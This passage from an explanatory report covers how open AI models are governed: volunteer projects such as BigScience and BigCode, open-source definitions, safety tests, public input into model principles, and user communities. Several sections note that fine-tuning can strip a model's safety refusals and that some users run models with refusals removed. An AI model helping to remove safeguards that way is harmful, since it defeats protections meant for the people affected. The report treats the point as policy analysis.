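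Private information was a more conventional safety problem, and BigCode handled it well. Public code often contains names, email addresses and passwords, which a model might memorise and repeat. Hugging Face spent $39,000 on 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries, who marked such details in 12,000 samples of code. BigCode trained a detector on these labels and used it to mask private details before training StarCoder. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of private details it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 90%, so it probably missed some. The work was cheap by the standards of AI development, but a volunteer group without a sponsor might not have been able to afford it.

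BigCode released its models under licences that restrict how they can be used, much like BLOOM's. Anyone who passes on StarCoder, or a modified version of it, must include the same or similar restrictions and a model card at least as good as the original. Community members also helped remove malicious files from the training data, although *StarCoder* warns that the model might still be able to write malware.

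Software Heritage, another outside organisation, had more influence over BigCode than any volunteer did because it could have withheld data that BigCode needed. It is a non-profit archive of source code, with a much larger collection than BigCode had gathered. It asked that models trained on its archive be open, that their developers identify the training data exactly, and that authors be able to exclude their code. BigCode committed to these principles and got access to the archive for StarCoder2.

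### Working in public

EleutherAI started in July 2020, when a group of mostly programmers and hobbyists set out to make a public copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. Anyone could join its discussions, whereas BigScience kept its own in an invitation-only chat. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a chat server with no formal membership, where almost every channel was public and some newcomers with no research experience were leading projects within weeks.

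This much openness can be a safety problem, because someone might post a dangerous finding before anyone has thought about whether to publish it. Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI considered the risks of its major releases carefully but could not check every conversation in the same way, and relied on community norms for the rest. Volunteers also lost interest or finished their work late.

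Although outsiders could see everything, EleutherAI's core team makes the final decisions about two widely used software tools it produces, one for training models and one for testing them. An interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the team wanted to avoid breaking the work of the many people who depend on these tools. Contributors have much more freedom in smaller projects, which they can organise themselves, and the staff sometimes ask a volunteer to lead an official project.

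Marin, a Stanford University project, shows more of its work. It describes itself as an open lab that shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time, and *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) adds the training logs to that list. Outsiders can follow the experiments on GitHub, suggest changes or contribute a new dataset or test. This has a safety advantage over releasing a finished model with all its documents, because someone who notices a harmful dataset can object before training ends. But objecting doesn't by itself keep the dataset out of training, and people who can watch the project decide which experiments get time on expensive computers don't necessarily have a vote.

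### Who has the final say

Linåker and colleagues provide the best comparison of such projects. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, and found five ways of organising the work.

| Form | Examples | Who holds control |
|---|---|---|
| A single company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company, which can choose whether to act on outside suggestions |
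| A single research institute | Ai2's Olmo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, although its partners and donors have some influence |
| Several institutions together | OpenGPT-X, a group of ten German organisations | The partners, who divide authority by formal agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group that works for the non-profit or is close to it |
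| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups for much of the work, but the company has great influence and sometimes the final say |

The study is limited by its reliance on one interviewee each for BigScience and EleutherAI. One of its four authors also works for Hugging Face, and another helped write BigCode's governance card. The researchers picked the projects for variety, so the table can't show how common each form is.

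Still, the wider community does not make the final decisions in any of the five forms. Volunteers often do work that those decisions depend on. The Polish foundation SpeakLeash, for example, collected more than 60,000 survey responses from its community about whether texts were toxic, but the founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models.

BigScience and BigCode gave their members a say in choices that a company would normally leave to its own staff. Volunteers in BigScience chose the values in the charter, helped to decide which uses to forbid and proposed tests for the model, including tests for bias. In BigCode, 15 volunteers inspected about 1,000 types of file for StarCoder2 and excluded 130 of them as poor training material.

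But the founders of both projects had settled the most important safety question, whether to release the model, before most of the volunteers arrived. *BLOOM* (2022) describes BigScience as a collaboration whose goal was to release a language model publicly. Before BigCode's organisers announced the project, they planned to train and release a model as good as OpenAI's Codex. The volunteers could influence the terms of release, but someone who thought the weights should stay private had little reason to join. Deciding on release in advance would matter far more for a model that could hack as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

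The membership was also lopsided. Developers and ethicists took part in both projects, but most of the BigScience members who answered the survey were computer scientists, and BigCode recruited researchers. Ordinary users had little part in either project, and people who might be harmed by others' use of the models had even less. Programmers whose code was in The Stack were a partial exception because they could remove their own work, but they could not vote on anything else.

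### What outlasted the projects

BigScience wound down in mid-2022. Its members kept working together "with less intensity than before", according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). Some took its methods to AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and others taught BLOOM additional languages. The charter included a promise to review and update the text when needed, but the group that had to keep that promise had largely dispersed.

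The licence has lasted longer. In August 2022 BigScience published a general version that any developer could attach to a model, and BigCode used the same approach for StarCoder. In June 2025, well over a thousand models on Hugging Face carried the original BLOOM licence, and a similar number carried BigCode's. The text could spread without help from the people who wrote it because other developers only had to copy it, but these counts don't show whether anyone obeys the terms.

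BigCode's data is still widely used. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI coding research, calls The Stack and its successor the most influential resource for training code models. A withdrawal list needs more upkeep than a licence because someone has to keep answering requests and publishing new versions of the dataset. Hughes and colleagues planned to do this every three months, and said that if they could no longer maintain the dataset, they would stop distributing it in its existing form. Stopping distribution would not affect the copies people already had. The dataset had been downloaded 50,200 times by May 2023, and the terms of use asked those users to switch to the newest version themselves.

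The right to withdraw may be more secure at Software Heritage, a permanent organisation that controls its own archive. It has started a successor project called CodeCommons. IEEE Spectrum's *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* (2025) reports that StarCoder2 exposed many inefficiencies in how people were building such models, and that the archive's principles still include a way for authors to opt out.

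EleutherAI was still running its tools and its public chat when Linåker and colleagues did their interviews. Marin was active in 2026, when its creator, Percy Liang, gave an invited talk, *Marin*, at a major AI conference (Liang, 2026). But neither makes the open models most people use, which come mainly from companies.

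## How do developers, experts and the public agree on safety standards?

BigScience and BigCode wrote rules for models that their own members were building. A standard for everyone's models is harder to agree on, because most of the people it would apply to take no part in writing it and can ignore it. Several organisations have tried to bring developers and experts together to write one, and AI companies have also asked ordinary people how a model should behave.

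### Guidance for everyone who handles a model

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. In October 2023 it published guidance, developed with more than 40 institutions, on releasing large general-purpose models. That version covered only the developers who train the models. Commenters wanted it to also cover the people who handle a model after its release, and in April 2024 Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop on how to divide the work. According to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (2024), 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society attended.

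Later in 2024, Partnership on AI expanded its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), and the new edition names a main actor for each measure. Developers should filter their training data and test the model before release. The tests can include fine-tuning the model to behave as badly as possible, since somebody else may do the same. People who adapt the model should try to preserve the original safeguards and add others that suit its new purpose. Hosting sites should take reports of harmful models and penalize uploaders who break the rules, with penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. Application builders should filter answers and watch for misuse. Partnership on AI lists users among the people involved but assigns them no measures.

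According to the guidance, some of these measures can achieve little. A hosting site has more control over people who log in to upload a model than over those who download it. Checking every model's documents before it goes online might catch more problems, but it would slow developers who publish frequent updates and could turn a hosting site from a neutral platform into a publisher.

Partnership on AI had final say over the text, but it can't make anyone follow the guidance. Many of the measures are things a company "could" do, and the guidance sets no test score that a model must reach before release. This vagueness presumably made it easier for so many institutions to agree. The organisation also hoped to influence the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is backed by a law. It is hard to tell whether the guidance has changed what developers do. It advises developers of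 the most advanced models to start with restricted access, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot also had commercial reasons to do that, and may never have read the guidance.

### The dispute over training data

The Open Source AI Definition covers what outsiders can inspect and whether a licence can forbid harmful uses, so it affects safety even though it is not a safety standard. The Open Source Initiative published a long account of how it wrote the definition, including the votes and many of the complaints.

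The organisation's board wanted support from people who develop AI systems, deploy them, use them or are affected by them. The last group, which it called "subjects", included people who had been refused a loan by an AI system. More than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part, and a consulting firm looked for people whom such projects usually leave out. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) lists over 100 participants from 27 countries, perhaps because it includes people who only attended workshops. The organisation estimated that 31% of the volunteers were developers and 90% were end users. It also counted nearly all of them as subjects, because AI developers had probably used their data. That definition covers almost everyone, so the figure doesn't show that people harmed by AI were well represented.

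In February 2024, four working groups each studied one AI system and voted on which of its components people would need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative classed a component as "required" if it received more than twice the average number of votes, and as "likely required" if it received between 1.5 times and twice the average. Training data fell into the next category, "maybe required". The organisation chose to require only the components in the top two categories, which excluded training data.

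The organisation admits the line was arbitrary. It wanted to know whether a definition that did not require training data would still exclude models like Llama. If so, it could include Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States.

The vote was also flawed because the group studying Llama 2, two of whose eight members worked for Meta, could cast a vote of minus one, which the other groups could not. When somebody pointed this out in September 2024, the organisation removed the negative votes, recounted and reported the same result. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post by Sam on the organisation's own forum, argued instead that a fair count would have made training data a requirement. Sam had transcribed all 18 of the organisation's public meetings on the definition, and noted that its leaders had suggested at the first one that a detailed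 description of the data might be enough. Sam concluded that corporate sponsors such as Cisco and Google had captured the process. The transcripts suggest that the leaders had an early preference, but they don't show that a sponsor caused it.

Both sides of the data question had good arguments. A researcher in the same forum thread explained that scientists improve a model by reproducing it, changing one thing and comparing the results. If they have to use different data, they can't tell whether their change or the data caused the improvement. On the other side, hospital patients may let a developer train a model on their records but not publish them. EU copyright law allows some training on protected works without allowing the developer to redistribute them. Another forum member described a model trained on satellite images. Anyone could download the images free from a government server,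 but the model's creator had no right to redistribute them.

The compromise was "data information", the detailed description that the final definition requires. Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* compares this to listing all the ingredients of a dish, where the cook bought them and how to prepare it. Some forum members proposed two labels, one for systems with open data and one for the rest, but the organisation wanted a single pass or fail. Its explanations have not been entirely consistent, as one of its articles lists "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer must release, which seems stricter than the definition.

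The board, which made the final decision, had set a deadline of October 2024 and required the definition to fit some existing systems. It approved the text that month. Volunteers had tried to check 13 systems against earlier drafts, but most couldn't find enough public documentation to finish. Pythia, Olmo, T5, Amber and CrystalCoder passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

BLOOM and StarCoder2 would meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI only if their licences changed. The initiative's volunteers had agreed that open source AI must allow any use, while the volunteers at BigScience, which developed BLOOM, had agreed to forbid harmful uses. Both groups had discussed the matter for months. Broad participation can therefore produce two standards that a developer can't follow at the same time.

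The argument continued after the definition came out. Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana ran for the organisation's board in 2025, and FOSS Force (2025) reported that they had campaigned to repeal the definition. *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (Open Source Initiative, 2025) states that the organisation left three candidates out of the final tally because two had not signed the board agreement and one had signed too late. FOSS Force named the three as Kuhn, Fontana and Bentley Hensel. Kuhn complained in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025) that candidates got 47 hours to sign, before they knew the results, and that this had never happened in earlier elections. With these candidates left out of the tally, the members never learned how much support there was for repeal.

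The Open Source Initiative had planned for a committee to suggest revisions to its Open Source AI Definition every quarter. In September 2026 its website still listed version 1.0, which accepted a detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself.

### A shared test and a shared tool

People who agree on a standard still need a way to measure whether a model meets it. In December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released a safety test called AILuminate. An open working group of companies, academics and civil society groups developed the test and sorted dangerous requests into 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons sends thousands of these requests to an AI system, uses other models to judge the answers, and gives the system one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent".

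MLCommons publishes practice requests but keeps the official ones secret, which makes it harder for developers to train a model just to pass. However, the public then has to trust MLCommons about what is in the test. The first version of the test used single requests, whereas someone looking for dangerous help may keep asking in different ways. A grade applies only to the system that MLCommons tested, so a fine-tuned version of an open model would need its own test.

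ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, takes the opposite approach and lets each developer choose the rules. This work centres on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight model that checks messages against a written policy. The model gives reasons for each decision. The policy is separate from the weights, so a developer can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for new kinds of harm and for developers who have too few examples to train an ordinary filter.

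OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST, a $27 million non-profit, in February 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST worked with OpenAI for months before the models' release that October, and the two wrote a guide to drafting policies. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) announced a ROOST Model Community, open to anyone, for people who use open models to protect online spaces. The community began with a hackathon in San Francisco that December, organised with OpenAI and Hugging Face.

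OpenAI later gave the community teen safety policies that it could adapt, translate and extend. This partly answers Hugging Face's complaint that OpenAI had released the tool openly but not the rules behind its own systems. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Teen safety policies gpt-oss-safeguard* that these don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

Each developer chooses its own policy, but OpenAI decides what goes into the next version of the model. In *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI commits to using the community's feedback. Two websites could run the same model with contradictory policies on hate speech, so ROOST makes a standard easier to apply but doesn't help people agree on one. The tool is also unreliable. Maginative reports that the larger version was right 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's own test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger model.

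### Letting the public write a constitution

Hardly any ordinary users took part in these four projects. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project tried to let the public write a model's principles directly. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a list of principles it called a constitution. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers to a request and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then uses those choices to train the model to give more answers like the ones picked.

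For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the company didn't track it. The researchers included only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, after a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a website based on Polis, software that the Taiwanese government had used to consult the public on how to regulate Uber. Each person saw short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

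The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. The vote on most statements was not close. Polis still sorted the participants into two opinion groups, shown as 708 and 386 people. Those numbers add up to more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper doesn't explain why.

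### Scoring agreement across groups

Ranking the statements by total support would have let the larger group outvote the smaller one every time. Huang and colleagues instead used a score called group-aware consensus, which comes from the creators of Polis. The software first puts people who voted alike into the same opinion group. It doesn't use their age, party or anything else about them. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, then estimate how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

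(agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates across all the groups. A "pass" counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted yet. They also stop a few early votes from having too much effect, but make little difference once there are hundreds of votes.

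Suppose there is one group of 300 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in the group of 300 | 285 | 210 |
| Agreements in the group of 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Overall agreement | 76% | 69.5% |
| Estimate for the larger group | 286/302 = 0.95 | 211/302 = 0.70 |
| Estimate for the smaller group | 21/102 = 0.21 | 69/102 = 0.68 |
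| Score | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but its score is less than half as high because most of the smaller group rejects it. This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the collective method is a kind of majority rule. A minority can keep a statement out if its members vote alike often enough for the software to group them together. Objectors scattered across both groups don't have this protection.

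However, the score can rank a statement that most of one group opposes above one that most of both groups support. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, consider groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. If 60% of each group agrees, multiplying the two rates gives 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group agree but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the result is 0.43. For a given number of supporters, the product is highest when equal numbers come from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. Remesh, a similar platform, instead uses the lowest approval rate in any group, which would favour the case where 60% of each group agrees.

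The result also depends on how the software groups participants. Polis creates between two and five groups, and a statement with 80% support in every group would score 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five. Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division because people who agree about politics may disagree about religion. They propose dividing the participants repeatedly, each time into those who approved of a particular statement and those who did not, and averaging the results. In their experiments, this method was much less sensitive than Polis's to missing votes, which are common because most participants see only a small share of the statements.

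### From votes to a trained model

Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the same number from the public's highest-scoring statements, which set the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They matched the numbers so that the training would work and the two constitutions would be comparable. However, this meant the cut-off was determined by the number of ideas in a company document rather than by anything the voters had said.

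They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

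The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did almost equally well in mathematics and on a broad test of knowledge. When a question gave too little information to answer, the public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, including disability. Its answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often.

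People who chatted with both models found little difference between them. The harm scores showed one barely significant difference, which is hard to interpret because the paper calls the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

Some individual answers did differ. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. When someone complained about a shopper with too many items in the express lane, the public model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, and the other said it would not be constructive to judge them. These examples fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences.

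The researchers also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. And the public never voted on what the model should do when principles conflict. Honesty and caution might conflict when a user asks for frank medical advice, for example, and the researchers left such choices to the model. So the experiment shows that public votes can change a model's training and, to some extent, its behaviour, but not that the model does what the voters wanted.

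### Asking people to judge answers

People can easily vote on principles, but they may endorse a principle and then dislike the answers it produces. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI therefore asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each review five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, rank four possible answers to each request, and explain their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

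OpenAI had another AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough guide to public support for the document, because the ranking model had learned from human preferences and had to interpret some vague rules.

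Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They sometimes had sensible reasons to overrule the participants. For instance, a person judging one political message has no reason to consider the effect of sending out a million. But OpenAI never showed the participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood their views correctly. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

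Meta's researchers found that asking people to choose between AI models' answers can miss their preferences, because the answers reflect a narrower range of values than people hold. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched each country's population. Each participant chose between AI-generated answers to 20 everyday requests, which the researchers had selected to reflect traditional values, secular values, a priority on security or a priority on self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers were secular and favored self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the preferences that people had shown.

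Developers usually collect preferences by asking people to choose among answers written by models. A grieving person might want an answer that mentions their faith, but a survey can't record that preference if all four options are secular. Only 15% of the four-answer sets that a model wrote in the usual way contained at least one answer with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues told a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Answers from this one model were better for learning people's different preferences than answers generated the usual way by all 21 models.

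They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. Anyone training an open model can use it, so it is more directly useful to the open model community than OpenAI's review. But it only records what people preferred, and the developer still decides whose preferences a model should follow when they conflict.

### Who chooses the questions

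A fair objection to these exercises is that the sponsor decides what people discuss. Whoever starts a Polis consultation writes the opening question and can supply the first statements and remove later ones. Anthropic's participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one. OpenAI admits that its choice of requests shaped the feedback it got.

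Even reasonable editing can remove something important. Huang and colleagues rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anything, so participants never voted on it. The question has since become practical, because many models can now send emails and use websites.

The sponsors' best reply is that participants can set much of the agenda. Only 21 of the statements in Anthropic's consultation came from the researchers, who doubt that these had much effect on the result. They also published the votes and their code, so an outsider can choose a different cut-off or try Blair and colleagues' scoring method and see which principles change. OpenAI and Meta published their data too. These checks can reveal bias in how the votes were counted, but they can't show what participants thought about questions that nobody asked.

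An independent organisation could set the questions instead. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but people would probably still suspect bias. The Open Source Initiative doesn't sell AI models, yet its critics still accused it of serving its sponsors and deciding the outcome in advance.

### What fine-tuning can undo

Agreed standards are also hard to enforce on open models. Suppose the public votes that a model should refuse to write malware, and a developer trains its next open model accordingly. Anyone can then fine-tune the model to remove the refusals, and the voters can't stop them. Partnership on AI acknowledges this danger in its guidance and recommends research into safeguards that are harder to remove, but says that research is at an early stage.

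One reply is that most people never change a model's behaviour. OpenAI similarly describes a model's defaults as "powerful". Fairer or more cautious defaults benefit everyone who uses the model unmodified, even if a few people change it. This is a good argument for harms that come from many ordinary conversations, such as stereotyped answers or poor advice to teenagers, but it is much weaker for harms that a single determined person can cause.

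Another reply is to keep the rule outside the weights. A company that runs an open model for its customers can check every message with gpt-oss-safeguard, which customers can't remove by fine-tuning. This protects people who use the company's service and lets the company adopt a new public decision within hours. But someone running the model at home can leave the check out.

Fine-tuning can also help people who lost the vote. A religious community that finds the default answers too secular can use the Community Alignment data to train a version that suits its members, without persuading the majority or asking the developer. This freedom is a strength of open models on questions of taste and belief, but it defeats the purpose of voting on malware, because people who want to make malware can fine-tune the model too.

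## Why is it hard to coordinate such different contributors?

People have to stay long enough to apply a rule, but most contributors to an open model leave within weeks. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) collected the public records of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or proposed changes. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people.

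The 8.5% sounds worse than it is, because many uploads are experiments that hardly anyone downloads. Models with longer discussions are more revealing, so Choksi and colleagues took those with at least 100 days of activity and measured participation from the date of each model's first comment. Even among these, participation peaked early, fell steeply, and settled at a low level after about 50 days.

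Users had moved on to newer models, not lost interest in open models altogether. Hugging Face had almost nine times as many comments in the last three months of the study as in the first three. For example, people who used MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips, moved to each new release and almost stopped discussing the one before. Choksi and colleagues call such groups "nomadic". They compare this to an open source software project whose members copied the code and left to start a rival every 50 days.

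Among models with at least ten contributors, activity declined more consistently in larger groups, whereas popular software projects usually last longer. Choksi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this happens because newer models replace older ones, and a large group presumably includes many people who came only for the launch. Part of the pattern may also be statistical, since a trend is harder to detect in the few scattered comments of a smaller group.

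A few groups did last, including one around Geneformer, a model that analyses gene activity. A researcher who maintains it for a consortium answered users' requests for code and data, and outsiders proposed real technical changes. Its users work in the same field, which probably gave them a reason to stay. But a long discussion doesn't necessarily mean that a group is governing itself. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on OpenAI's speech model Whisper, mostly to help people with technical problems. Many of the comments on Meta's Llama 3 came from people Meta had refused access, and some users directed them to copies that others had uploaded.

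Someone who will be using a different model next month has little reason to argue about the rules for the current one, whereas the farmers and fishers Ostrom studied could expect to deal with the same neighbours for years.

One remedy is to build shared rules around things that outlast a single model. Choksi and colleagues suggested looking for longer-lived communities on Discord and Reddit. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied one of these, r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Members kept improving tools that work with many models, such as llama.cpp, which runs them on ordinary hardware. When updates kept making older model files unusable, members backed a common file format. Lasting cooperation is therefore possible, but the projects that Lee and colleagues describe made models easier to run, test or build on,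 and none was a safeguard.

### Why outsiders rarely improve a model

Nobody can correct a model's weights line by line, as programmers did with OpenSSL's code. Developers also rarely retrain a model after release because they would rather use the computing time for its successor. Outsiders therefore mostly improve the documentation. They also can't credibly threaten to copy the project and continue it without its leaders, as unhappy programmers can, because most of a model's users have switched to other models before a rival version could build a community.

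Joining before the release is harder still. A developer at Ai2, which publishes far more about its models than most, told Linåker and colleagues that the institute has to agree on outside collaborations before starting work because they change the experiments. An interviewee from the Polish foundation SpeakLeash said that involving 300 people in training would be "very unoptimized" and that few people in Poland had the skills. Training is also expensive. The German consortium OpenGPT-X used 800,000 GPU hours to train a fairly small model. Many companies also keep their training methods secret, so outsiders who object to a safety decision often learn of it only after the developer has made it.

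Some projects deal with this by giving outsiders tasks they can do separately. Hugging Face released FineWeb 2, a multilingual text collection, and asked people to judge the quality of the text in their own languages, a task that required no technical background. Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages, invites anyone who tests a new model to add the results to its public ranking. One contributor supplied scores for GPT-4.1, which the original team had not covered.

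Volunteers can also pool their computing power. A member of r/LocalLLaMA fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to make larger versions, so others donated the computing power to train versions with up to 30 billion parameters. However, the volunteers were only fine-tuning, and even their largest version was small compared with Kimi K2, a popular open model from 2025 with a trillion parameters. *Charting a path forward for global collaboration in open source AI* (Osborne, 2025) reports that participants at a 2025 forum wanted governments to provide more public computing power. BigScience showed that volunteers with a public supercomputer can build a large model, but not that they will stay to maintain it.

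### A few developers and many repackagers

Most people who adapt open language models start from the work of one company. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69% of the new derivatives of the main open language models in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads that month, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined. Automated downloads inflate such counts, especially for small models, and Alibaba had just released a new version.

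Other figures suggest that influence has spread. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, including image and speech models. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated people's share rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads became less concentrated until 2024, then more concentrated in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that no open model handled more than a quarter of the text that open models processed there. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter a poor guide to overall use because its range of models and users is limited.

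These findings are compatible because many people adapt and distribute models, but only a few companies train the original models. Among models uploaded in the year to August 2025, a group called lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. It mainly converts other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently.

Concentration could make coordination easier. An agreement between Alibaba, DeepSeek and a few large repackagers would reach far more users than an appeal to the nearly 248,000 authors in Choksi and colleagues' data, but it would leave most of those authors and nearly all users without a say. Repackagers also can't easily check the models they pass on when the original developers disclose little about them. The share of downloads that went to models with publicly available training data fell from 79% in the years up to 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

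Longpre and colleagues published their download data and a live dashboard so that anyone can see which companies are gaining influence. This helps outsiders decide which ones to press for a safety rule, but it gives them no power over those companies.

### What users want from open models

Even a stable community would have to settle conflicts over what open models are for. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and read a sample of the most discussed ones. The paper gives the sample's size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. Busy threads probably overrepresent strong opinions, so the study shows which views existed but can't establish how common they were.

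Members wanted control over the models they used. Some complained that companies had changed closed models without warning and broken their work. One used AI in therapy and had to keep patients' information on a local machine. Another calculated that processing eight billion tokens, or fragments of text, cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest online service.

Many also wanted models that refuse less. They called the safety filters of closed models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Their uses for models with the refusals removed included horror stories and sexual role-play. In a wish list for Google's next Gemma model, members asked for looser content filters and support for more languages.

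Members were similarly suspicious of regulation. They objected to SB-1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down certain models, which they cannot do for copies people have already downloaded. Some thought large companies used "safety" to keep out competitors. Others expected a ban to drive people from Hugging Face to anonymous file-sharing, where downloads would be more dangerous. Members generally did not think misuse justified limiting fine-tuning, since bad actors would exist with or without open models. Some also had money at stake because they sold customised models to businesses.

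Safety researchers worry about some of the same features that these users value. When a company silently updates a closed model, the change may break someone's software, but it may also fix a dangerous flaw. Running a model locally protects a patient's privacy but can also hide a criminal's requests. The argument that bad actors will always exist is weak, because a capable model can make them more effective or increase their number. The users' complaint about filters is stronger when the only person at risk is the adult using the model. Most of the discussion took place before open models could hack as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so opinions on the forum may have changed.

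The two sides have some common ground. Researchers have used open models to audit training data and find weaknesses in safeguards, and some forum members also want developers to publish their data and code. Lee and colleagues propose that regulation depend on where and how people use a model, as well as on how much computing power its training required. A therapist's private system would then face different rules from a public chatbot. Lee and colleagues give no evidence from a place that has tried this, and private misuse would remain hard to detect.

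Choksi and colleagues note that a community is more productive when a model's permitted uses match what its users want. Their example is OrangeMix, an anime-drawing model with an enthusiastic following. But harmony among users doesn't mean that everyone affected is satisfied. OrangeMix's creator warned that many of the models merged into it relied on a leaked model trained on images from legally doubtful sources.

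### Who should answer for harm

People who all care about responsible AI can disagree about who should pay when an open model causes harm. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, describe a two-day workshop for which 75 people registered. More than half were academics, 20% came from civil society or non-profits, and about 15% came from industry. On the second day, mixed groups of seven to nine people imagined a desirable world ten years ahead and then planned how to reach it. They agreed fairly easily on goals such as shared prosperity, democratic control of AI and respect for human rights, but contradictions appeared in their plans.

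One proposal was a "safe harbor for open developers", which would protect them from legal penalties for releasing a model, and another was to make them liable for foreseeable harms. Supporters of a safe harbor fear that volunteers who might be sued will stop publishing, while supporters of liability reply that developers who don't have to pay for any of the harm have too little reason to prevent it. A law could partly satisfy both sides by protecting only developers who take certain precautions, but someone would still have to choose those precautions.

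Participants also disagreed about whether to hold open models to higher ethical standards than closed ones. Some saw better ethics as a reason to prefer open models. Others warned that extra duties would discourage contributors who have much less money than OpenAI or Google.

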